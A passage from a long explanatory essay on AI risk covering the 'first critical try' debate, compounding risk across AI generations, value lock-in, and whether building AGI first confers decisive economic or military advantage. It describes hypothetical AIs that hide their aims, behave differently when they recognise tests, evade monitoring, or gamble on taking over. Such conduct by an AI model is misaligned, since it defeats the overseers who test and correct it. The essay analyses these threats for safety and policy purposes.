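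Yudkowsky describes a drastic shift from low-intelligence to high-intelligence systems. Christiano also disputed this, arguing that developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable, so no foreseeable method requires its good behaviour to persist through one enormous jump in capability.

His subtler answer about deception was that researchers can study deceptive AIs in advance. If they can't solve deception, everyone dies regardless of what other problems it was hiding, and if they can, they can go on to study those problems. So the hidden half of the list adds less to the danger than Yudkowsky suggests. This seems right, but it assumes that researchers will still have time to study the remaining problems after they have solved deception.

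Christiano worried that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so practical failures wouldn't force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in 2022 and restated his view in the comments on *Irretrievability*. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but he thinks people can substantially lower the probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability by preparing with weaker AIs. They can study those AIs, use them to do alignment research, and make the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. A commenter on *The problem*, an essay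 from Yudkowsky's institute, guessed that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

Yudkowsky answers that he never denied that people learn from experiments, and that what matters is whether they learn enough. One of his defenders compared the dispute to a conversation in which a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent and is told that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer the question.

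Yudkowsky's example of learning a great deal and still falling short is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test parts on Earth, and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, causing the engine to explode when it restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months exactly. Yudkowsky argues that the change from safe AI to superintelligence will be far greater than the change from those tests to the flight, and that developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe.

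AI also differs from a space probe in that it can respond to its situation. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this point in material accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe national dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could easily throw him out, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI too weak to take over is in the same position as Bob in the town.

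Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the analogy leaves out the many generations of Bobs that there will be. In the discussion of his post *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025), he argued that companies will give them the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, and perhaps eventually something like a real town to run. Each generation will have a chance to do real harm. The argument requires every Bob to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak instead expects to see failures that grow in size. He thinks that if it all ends badly, people will have had "many shots and missed them all".

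The other side replied that fixing all those failures still leaves the final step untested. Suppose developers catch ten AIs scheming and improve their monitoring each time. They still won't know whether it can stop an AI that is able to take over until they face one. If the monitoring fails then, they can't improve it again. Barak answers that no sharp boundary separates AIs that could take over from those that couldn't. In his view, there is a long series of systems, and the task is always to get from the existing ones to the next.

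In the same discussion, Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research gave the simplest statement of the optimistic view. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, because few of the countless differences between the two places affect it. Shlegeris accepts that conditions in which a mistake is fatal differ from conditions in which it isn't. But he says they might still be similar in the relevant respects, and that an abstract argument can't show otherwise.

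The two sides disagree less than the tone of the argument suggests. Both accept that some failures would be final and that experiments teach something useful. They disagree about how well lessons from AIs that can't take over will transfer to AIs that can. As several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay said, this is a question of degree, and analogies can't settle it. Some machines fail in a new environment, as the Mars Observer probe did, while others work perfectly well when moved to a new place such as Australia.

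In those comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that an attempt is "first" to the extent that it differs from everything people have tried before, and "critical" to the extent that failure is unacceptable. For example, launching astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is critical but not really first. He then lists ways an AI at the critical moment may differ from the AIs people have tested. Its design or training may be new. It may be able to tell when it is being tested. Its views may also change, because it will have encountered more ideas and argued with more copies of itself than in any test.

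AI differs from almost everything else engineers build in that it can recognise when it is being tested. Kokotajlo compares it to a spacecraft whose software, which nobody can read, behaves one way during tests and another with astronauts on board.

His phrasing also suggests what developers can do. They can make an attempt less of a first try by running large, realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring that limit the damage from a failure. Both depend partly on experiments, and researchers have begun to measure how well good behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

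### Many critical tries

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, although the phrase "first critical try" can suggest that one success would be enough. He expects several because each generation of AI may help to build the next, and a well-behaved generation could still produce a badly behaved successor. He notes that with just two independent tries and a one-in-three chance of failure at each, disaster is more likely than not. The chance of getting through both is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%.

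The general rule is to multiply the chances of success. If the risk of disaster at the first system is *p*₁, at the second *p*₂, and so on, then the chance of getting through *n* systems safely is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose that developers build 50 dangerous systems in turn and that each carries a 1% risk. The chance of surviving all of them is about 60% (0.99^50), even though most people would call any one of them fairly safe. After 100 systems the chance is 37%, and it approaches zero as the series continues.

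The result changes a great deal if the risk doesn't stay the same. The table starts with a 1% risk in every row.

| How the risk changes | Chance of no disaster after 10 systems | After 50 systems | If the series never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth with each system | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Halves with each system | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Rises by a twentieth with each system | 88% | 12% | 0% |

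If the first system has a 1% risk of causing the disaster and each later system's risk is a tenth lower than the one before (0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on), nearly all the danger comes early. Even if the series went on forever, the risks would add up to only 10%, and people would have about a 90% chance of never suffering the disaster. In general, people have some chance of staying safe forever only if the sum of all the risks in the endless series is finite.

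The table's bottom row is the most worrying. There the risk grows by a twentieth with each new system, which is hard to notice from one to the next, but by the fiftieth system it has reached 11%. Risks might well rise, since each new system is more capable than the last and competition may leave less time to test it. They might also fall, as developers gain experience and safer AIs help with the work. Whether they rise or fall depends largely on how well lessons from earlier systems apply to later ones.

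The same arithmetic applies to the idea that developers should advance in small steps, so that each system closely resembles the one before. Smaller steps mean building more systems, each with its own risk. If developers build 100 systems instead of 50 and halve the risk of each, their overall chance of success hardly changes. They gain only if doubling the number of systems cuts the risk of each by more than half. With 100 systems at a risk of 0.25% each, for example, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 78%.

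These figures are all calculated as if the risks were independent, but they may not be. Perhaps a single safety method either works for every system or fails at the first real test, with a 1% chance of failure. The chance of getting through all 50 systems is then 99%, and passing the first test is good evidence that the rest will be safe. That evidence is much weaker if an AI might be hiding its aims until it has a better opportunity, because such an AI would also behave well at first.

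Marks thinks the series will end after a finite number of rounds, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can deal properly with whatever comes next. Kokotajlo also expects that somebody will eventually find a method that works for all later generations, though people may not understand it. Another commenter doubts that this would settle the matter, because even if one AI cared about people, many competing AIs would have to keep building successors that care about people, without ever getting it wrong.

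Kokotajlo's estimates depend heavily on the circumstances. He would give people about a two-in-three chance of success if they faced a single critical try with the usual amount of over-optimism. After adding further critical tries, poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy between companies, and above all the pressure of the race, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep to their present plans. His overall estimate of the chance of failure is lower, because governments might agree on rules that remove some of these problems. These are rough personal judgments, but most of the pessimism comes from conditions that people could change.

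### Rulers and values that never change

People could also make a permanent mistake with an AI that does exactly what they ask. Bostrom allowed for this in 2002, when he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Billions of people could survive a catastrophe of the second kind. One of Bostrom's examples was a repressive totalitarian regime that ruled the whole world.

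In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts such outcomes by who wants them. A small group may force a terrible society on everyone else. A society that nobody wants may also persist because people can't coordinate to change it. Or most people may mistakenly want a terrible society, perhaps because their moral view leaves out something very important. This last case is the hardest to guard against, since the people who want the society wouldn't look for a way out.

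William MacAskill, another philosopher, is mainly concerned with values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he discusses ancient China, where many schools of thought competed for centuries. The Qin dynasty then tried to suppress its rivals' ideas. The Han dynasty, which followed, adopted Confucianism, which shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. MacAskill compares a society's values to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. He fears that AGI could fix whichever values happened to be dominant in place everywhere at once.

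The most detailed account of how this might work is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A computer can store many copies of a detailed description of the goals of an institution's founders, or even of an AI that holds those goals, and correct any copy that becomes corrupted. The founders' intentions therefore needn't become less clear over time, as those behind a written constitution do. AIs that share the goals can then do the institution's work. They don't age, and whoever runs the institution can compare them with the stored originals and replace any that have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that AGI would make this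 possible, not that anyone will do it.

Some decisions could have long-lasting effects without anyone seizing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists challenges ahead that include deciding what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space.

The obvious objection to the idea of permanent rule is that rulers have often expected their rule to last forever and been wrong. The first Qin emperor planned for a dynasty of ten thousand generations, but it fell about fifteen years after he unified China. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, which lasted twelve years. Judging by this history, anyone who claims to have built a permanent regime is very likely wrong.

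The strength of this record as evidence depends on why those regimes fell. Rulers died, and their heirs wanted something different or fought one another. Soldiers refused to fire on crowds. Foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely argue that AGI could remove these causes. An AI administrator would have no heirs, an army of machines needn't sympathise with protesters, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Past regimes had none of these advantages, so their collapse is weak evidence that a regime with all of them would fall too.

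The objection still has some force, because a regime that hopes to last forever faces a risk of collapse every year, and that risk accumulates just as it does for people who repeatedly build dangerous AIs. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime must keep its yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. At a yearly risk of one in a thousand, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even five thousand years. Defenders of the lock-in argument can answer that the risk would fall as the regime eliminated its rivals and improved its defences, as in the table's second row. They may be right, but that is a lot to expect from institutions that nobody has built yet.

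Progress on alignment also reduces the danger of one kind of permanent mistake while making the other more feasible. Rulers who want AIs to preserve their values for a million years need those AIs to stay loyal through countless upgrades. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, these rulers would probably lose control of their AIs. If it turns out to be easy, there is more reason to fear whoever owns the AIs, though less reason to fear the AIs themselves.

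Lock-in could be disastrous even if it didn't last a million years. A regime that lasted three centuries would be permanent for everyone who spent their whole life under it. The rulers of ancient China kept one body of ideas in official favour for far longer than that, without AI.

MacAskill proposes keeping the future open for as long as possible, so that people can keep debating values and correcting mistakes. This treats the ability to choose later as valuable in itself, as economists do when they study irreversible investments. But to stop anyone from locking in the world's values too early, people may have to make some institutions and ideas, such as free debate and limits on power, very hard to change. MacAskill calls this difficulty the lock-in paradox.

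## The argument that the first to build AGI takes everything

Locking in the world's values requires power over the world. According to the first-mover premise, building AGI first could be enough to gain that power.

People who talk about winning the race to AGI may mean any of three things. With market dominance, one company sells most of the world's AI, much as one company handles most of the world's web searches. With economic dominance, one country or bloc becomes so much more productive than the others that they can't catch up by ordinary means. With military control, somebody has a decisive strategic advantage and can force everyone else to submit. A company or country can easily achieve one of these without the others. A company that controls a whole market still has to pay taxes and obey courts, and a rich country can't just give orders to a poor one that has nuclear weapons. The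 one-chance argument depends on military control, or something that reliably leads to it, but much of the evidence is about economic advantage.

### Lead time and takeoff speed

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Bostrom's answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one in capability. In the historical cases he looked at, the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. Whether such a lead is enough depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes a week, a project with a three-month lead will finish before its nearest rival has started. If it takes ten years, the rival will reach each stage three months after the leader and never be far behind.

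Suppose the leading project's capability doubles every *D* months, and the second project follows the same path *L* months behind. Then the leader is always 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the second project.

| Capability doubles every | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4 times | 256 times |
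| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

A six-month lead is thus worth a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles yearly and 64 if it doubles monthly. A rival could perhaps make up for the first with more money or better planning, but probably not for the second. (The 17 million isn't a forecast. It means that the leader would have run into some physical limit long before the follower got going.)

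Bostrom added that a takeoff may speed up, which helps the leader further. If the first doubling of capability takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, and the second project follows the same path six months later, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable at first. But the leader completes its tenth doubling just before the follower completes its second, and by then it is more than 250 times as capable, although it is still six months ahead.

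All this assumes that the follower takes as long over each step as the leader did. Followers often go faster, because they can copy or steal the leader's work, or train on its outputs. Bostrom listed the spread of ideas among the things that could narrow the gap, along with regulation and governments seizing the leader's gains. He expected states to watch AI projects closely, or take them over, if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. Large projects would be easy to find, but a small one kept secret from the start might not be, and a small team might be enough if most of the necessary ideas were already public.

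The idea of doubling "capability" is also vague. Grace pointed out that even an AI that could do more than the rest of humanity combined might give nobody a strategic advantage, because different owners could be running its copies for different purposes. Grace thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies. If a company sold versions of its AI to thousands of organisations, its AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but the copies would be working for much of society, so the company would dominate the market without having military control.

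### Christiano's reply to Bostrom

Paul Christiano wrote in a short reply to Grace's discussion that new technologies usually spread around the world, or at least through one side in a war. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's smaller size. The group also has a strong reason to sell the technology, since it is worth more when more people use it. So anyone who expects AI to give a small group control of the world has to explain what makes AI unusual.

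Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be about $10 trillion, a modest share of the total, and a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. His estimate is less reassuring for bigger companies, since one that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion.

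A reader objected that a project needn't outproduce the world, since it could defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano doubted this because he thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal without serious consequences. He took one exception more seriously. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. But this would have to happen quickly and unexpectedly, because otherwise people would bid up the price of those resources in advance.

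Like Bostrom, Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world didn't expect them. But he didn't think such changes were likely, and without them he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

### Can a slow takeoff have a winner?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a winner could emerge even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He assumed, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

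He began with military history. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he thought, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have outrated the whole world of 1910 by about 400 points on the rating system used in chess, where a lead that size means winning about nine games in ten. This slightly overstates Germany's advantage, since an army sent back in time would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts. If a thirty-year lead was once enough, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of four months to three years should be enough in future.

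Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer people who had told him that no project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them private. Everyone can use what others publish, so the project that has kept the most discoveries private has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. He thought a company could live on investors' money for about five years while keeping its discoveries private. He also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because companies would still consist of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

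(Kokotajlo illustrated this with a project whose lead shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own conversion it should be 5 to 50 years, and the lower end of that falls well short of thirty.)

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time, a more serious error that none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he calls it his "big mistake" and recommends against including the original essay in a collection of the year's best.

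Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows about, which puts it three years ahead. If progress everywhere then becomes ten times faster, its rivals can make 300 discoveries in under four months, so its lead shrinks to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret discoveries, or thirty years' worth at the old speed. Keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff is therefore almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century, which no country managed to do.

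Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. This represents the case where every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90% of the discoveries a project uses are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time. Grace made a related point in 2014, that as long as most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast.

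The correction damages the argument, and Kokotajlo admitted that it brought him close to the opposite conclusion. He told a commenter that a "strong automatic force" makes dominance unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff, but that this force is weak if one project does much of the work itself. He still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. Another commenter suggested that hoarding would become easier if research sped up but spying didn't. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would help enough.

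Kokotajlo's thirty-year figure is also based on great powers that each already had a sizeable share of the world's industry and weapons, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead a company would have to be. Christiano had told him it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and had objected only to the idea that smaller entities could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by war, probably after AIs had already taken over the company.

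### RAND's model of economic dominance

These arguments all depend on whether an early lead tends to shrink or grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American policy institute RAND, models what determines this. The title refers to a lead that economic feedbacks keep widening until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

Sytsma imagines two economies, a leader and a follower, and keeps track of four gaps between them:

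- the technology gap, *x*: how much better the leader's AI is;
- the deployment gap, *z*: how much more of it the leader's economy uses;
- the hardware gap, *h*: how much more the leader has of the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on;
- the capital gap, *k*: how much more the leader has of everything else that investment buys, such as factories.

The gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two sides are equal, and an income gap of 4.6 means the leader's income is a hundred times the other side's. As long as there is enough hardware, the income gap is *y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*).

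The leader starts with a temporary advantage. After it fades, the gaps act on each other. Better AI is cheaper and more reliable, so firms use more of it. Using it produces data and experience, which make it better. Higher income pays for more hardware, and hardware allows more use. Working against all this, the follower copies, invests and catches up. In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment responds at once, two equations decide the outcome:

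growth of *x* = *ax* + *βz*

growth of *z* = *bz* + *ρx*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would change by itself, and they are negative if the follower tends to catch up. *β* is the strength of learning from use, and *ρ* is how much an improvement in technology increases use. The gaps close only if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*, so catching up has to be stronger than the feedback between technology and use.

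Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, so that *ab* = 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01, and equal gaps halve about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the gaps double about every seven years, even though the follower copies just as fast. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the ratio, and technology that was 1.5 times as good as the follower's becomes 2.25 times as good.

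If *a* is positive, the condition can't hold. A better AI then directly widens the technology gap by helping to build the next one, and the lead grows no matter how quickly the follower adopts AI. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion this way.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead. The leader's higher income buys more chips, which allow more use, and that use improves the technology. Let *c* be the rate at which the hardware gap would change by itself, and *μ* the strength of the link from income to hardware. If investment is fast, the gaps widen when *βμ* is greater than *a*(*c* + *μ*). Slow investment in other capital mostly delays this result, because it doesn't affect the loop between technology and use.

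Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AGI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Yearly change in the technology gap by itself (*a*) | −0.30 to +0.50 |
| The same for the deployment gap (*b*) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| The same for the hardware gap (*c*) | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Learning from use (*β*) | 0 to 1 |
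| Effect of better technology on use (*ρ*) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of income on hardware (*μ*) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Productivity of an AI worker compared with a human | 1 to 16 times |
| Initial advantage in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 a year each, for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

Some of these numbers are based on history, such as the range for deployment, which comes from the spread of smartphones. Others are close to guesses. The 16 comes from assuming that an AI works all week instead of 40 hours, or about four times as long, and is up to four times as efficient. The initial advantages also aren't always small. At the top of the range, a two-year advantage puts the leader about seven times ahead in technology alone.

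The gaps tended to close in about 21% of the runs and to widen in the other 79%. Sytsma counts widening as a decisive economic advantage, but the size of the lead varied greatly. In 2,024 runs, about 51% of all runs, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years. In the remaining 28%, the leader was on average only about 30% richer by the end, a smaller gap than the one between many countries today. Longer initial advantages and faster investment made the hundredfold gap more common, from 39% of runs with a three-month advantage and slow investment to 62% with a two-year advantage and fast investment.

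These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they should not be read as probabilities. The range runs from −0.30 to +0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws are positive, and the gap widens in every run with a positive draw. This accounts for most of the 79%. Comparing runs with and without an intelligence explosion (a positive *a*) is more informative. Runs with one made up 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold cases, or 96%. Nearly four in five of the roughly 2,500 runs with an intelligence explosion ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the roughly 1,500 without one, or about one in eighteen. In 80 of those 82, the leader kept turning its income into hardware, and in the other two the loop between technology and use was enough.

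So nearly everything depends on whether *a* can be positive. To set an upper limit for *a*, Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in effectiveness every six months, and supposes that automating AI research makes this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the software progress matters to the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap between the two sides after copying and leaks. This gives an upper limit of about 0.5. He chose the quarter for simplicity, but Christiano and Kokotajlo were arguing about how large that remaining gap would be. If rivals could copy nearly all of the extra progress, *a* would be close to zero or below it even during an intelligence explosion. How long leads last in the AI industry is therefore better evidence on whether *a* can be positive than the simulations are.

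### How early a follower would have to act

Sytsma also repeated the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. Under a policy he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes it harder for the leader to build more. Under ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

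| Situation and policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion, containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No explosion, denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No explosion, containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

During an intelligence explosion, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year in the cases where it didn't prevent the gap. Starting earlier helped, but the best result was only about one success in four. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength, and warns that a government that waits for proof may act too late. This conclusion fits the explosion runs better than the other runs, in which strong denial worked nearly as well after a moderate delay.

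Denial does poorly because it lowers *a* too little. Medium denial lowers it by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, so if *a* is 0.3, it stays well above zero and the lead keeps growing. A policy that cut further into the leader's research, or a treaty that slowed both sides, might do much better, but Sytsma didn't test either. The follower must also be able to carry out the policy. Today's chip export controls work because the countries that impose them dominate the supply of advanced chips, and a country that is already five times poorer than its rival may have nothing comparable to withhold.

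Another assumption in Sytsma's model is that AI can do any work that people do, so a shortage of human workers never holds the leader back. In a version where AI only partly replaces people, he found that the timing of dominance could change but dominance was still possible. He also assumes that AI is reliable and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. This rules out the kind of mistake that worries Yudkowsky, so the model can show what a lead might be worth but not whether racing for it would be worth the risk.

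In the model, there are only two sides, so third countries can't form an alliance against the leader. The rates of catching up also stay the same however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap could become very large but stable instead of widening endlessly.

### The country that uses AI best

Sytsma contrasts the idea of runaway leads with an older view in economics that AGI would transform the world but eventually spread around it, as earlier inventions did. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, that are useful in almost every industry. Their benefits come slowly, often over decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around them. Ding argues that the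 country that spreads such a technology most widely through its own economy gains the most, even if another country invented it or has more advanced companies. He particularly emphasises the need for large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.

Ding's argument weakens the link between being first and winning, which the model largely assumes. Sytsma allows the same side to start with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware all at once. On Ding's account, one country might have the best laboratories while another makes better use of what they produce, so that *x* favours one and *z* the other. A country that is good at adopting AI could still pull a long way ahead.

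The main doubt about applying this to AGI is that people did the adapting in Ding's cases. An AI that can do any office job could presumably also help a firm reorganise itself, train its staff and rewrite its software. If so, adoption might take years instead of decades. Building power stations and changing laws would still take time, as Mallaby argues, and a rival could use that time to catch up. Ding's history is good evidence about AI that helps people work, but weaker evidence about AI that replaces them.

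### From wealth to military control

The people most eager to race to AGI are mainly thinking of its military value. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the reasoning behind such claims. In this argument, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and scientific progress and improve a country's decisions. The country would gain a massive economic and technological lead, which would become a military one.

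The argument's last step, from building AGI first to dominating everyone else, is an obvious place for it to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. Sytsma explicitly declines to draw that conclusion. He says that whether a rich country could turn its wealth into military or political dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices that his model leaves out.

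Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to the first country with AGI dominating the others. As *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* explains, a country can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy or disable all of those weapons, including missiles on submarines, kill the leaders who could order their use, or protect its own population with missile defences or shelters. Superintelligence might eventually make one of these possible. But new weapons require physical experiments, materials and factories as well as intelligence, and they may fail when first used in combat. The attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, since a few surviving missiles could destroy its largest cities.

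A big enough economic lead could weaken this protection. In Sytsma's hundredfold case, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend as much on it in one year as the follower's entire economy produced in ten. A country so far behind probably could not keep its submarines hidden or its networks secure forever. A leader that is only 30% richer could not outspend its rival on this scale. An extreme economic lead therefore probably does lead to military control, but this could take many years. Even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, hundredfold gaps took about ten years on average to develop, which is a long time for rivals to see what is coming and respond.

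A company would have a different problem, because it operates inside a state with an army and police. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes weapons that work as open threats from those that work only while they are secret. A government can announce a new missile and expect others to back down, but an AI company with a hidden swarm of drones loses its advantage as soon as the government finds out. A company could therefore win the whole market without getting any closer to military control, unless it kept its most dangerous abilities secret or gained influence over the government.

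Those who can take over may also choose not to. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. One reader in Grace's group illustrated this with a gamble that offers a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. A government would probably refuse, but an AI that cared only about its expected share of the distant future might accept. If so, the first-mover premise is more worrying when the winner is an AI than when the winners are its owners.

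What the winner would gain also affects how much anyone should sacrifice to come first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody speaks of a race to have the highest national income. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage would be such a line. If no country can gain that advantage, they argue, one that falls behind in AI still loses something valuable, but the leader can't dominate all the others combined, and they may still catch up.

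## Formal models of waiting and racing

A developer that could gain a great deal by building AGI first might still do better to wait. Economists have studied such choices for decades, and the simplest models leave out rivals.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to flood a wild valley behind a dam. People who leave the valley alone this year can still build the dam next year, but they can't restore the valley once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, this irreversibility counts against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known is called option value.

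Suppose a developer could build AGI today. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe, which would bring a gain of 100, and a 10% chance that it causes a disaster, which would bring a loss of 500. Building now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so it is better than never building. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the system is safe but would cut the gain to 90. The developer would then build only a safe system, and waiting would have an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81. The delay reduces the expected benefit by 9 but avoids an expected loss of 50.

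Waiting has this advantage only if the developer learns something during the year. If the developer learned nothing and built the system anyway, waiting would be worth only 31, less than building at once. The test doesn't have to be very good, though. If it never flagged a safe system as dangerous and caught a dangerous one half the time, waiting would be worth 56. Waiting would still be better than building at once if such a test caught more than about 18% of dangerous systems.

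The premise that early failures teach too little weakens the case for a short pause. If a year of testing weak systems reveals almost nothing about strong ones, waiting that year has little option value. Someone who accepts the premise needs a different argument for caution, such as that the risk is too high to build the system at all.

### The cost of delay

In the example, a year's delay loses only a tenth of the benefit. Bostrom (2026) objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also causes irreversible losses. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and reverse ageing would come too late for them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

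In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the choice is to launch now or never, and launching carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, launching gives people more years on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

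Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Each year of delay costs lives but gives researchers time to make the system safer. Suppose that their work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year, and that people want as many years of life as possible on average. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*),

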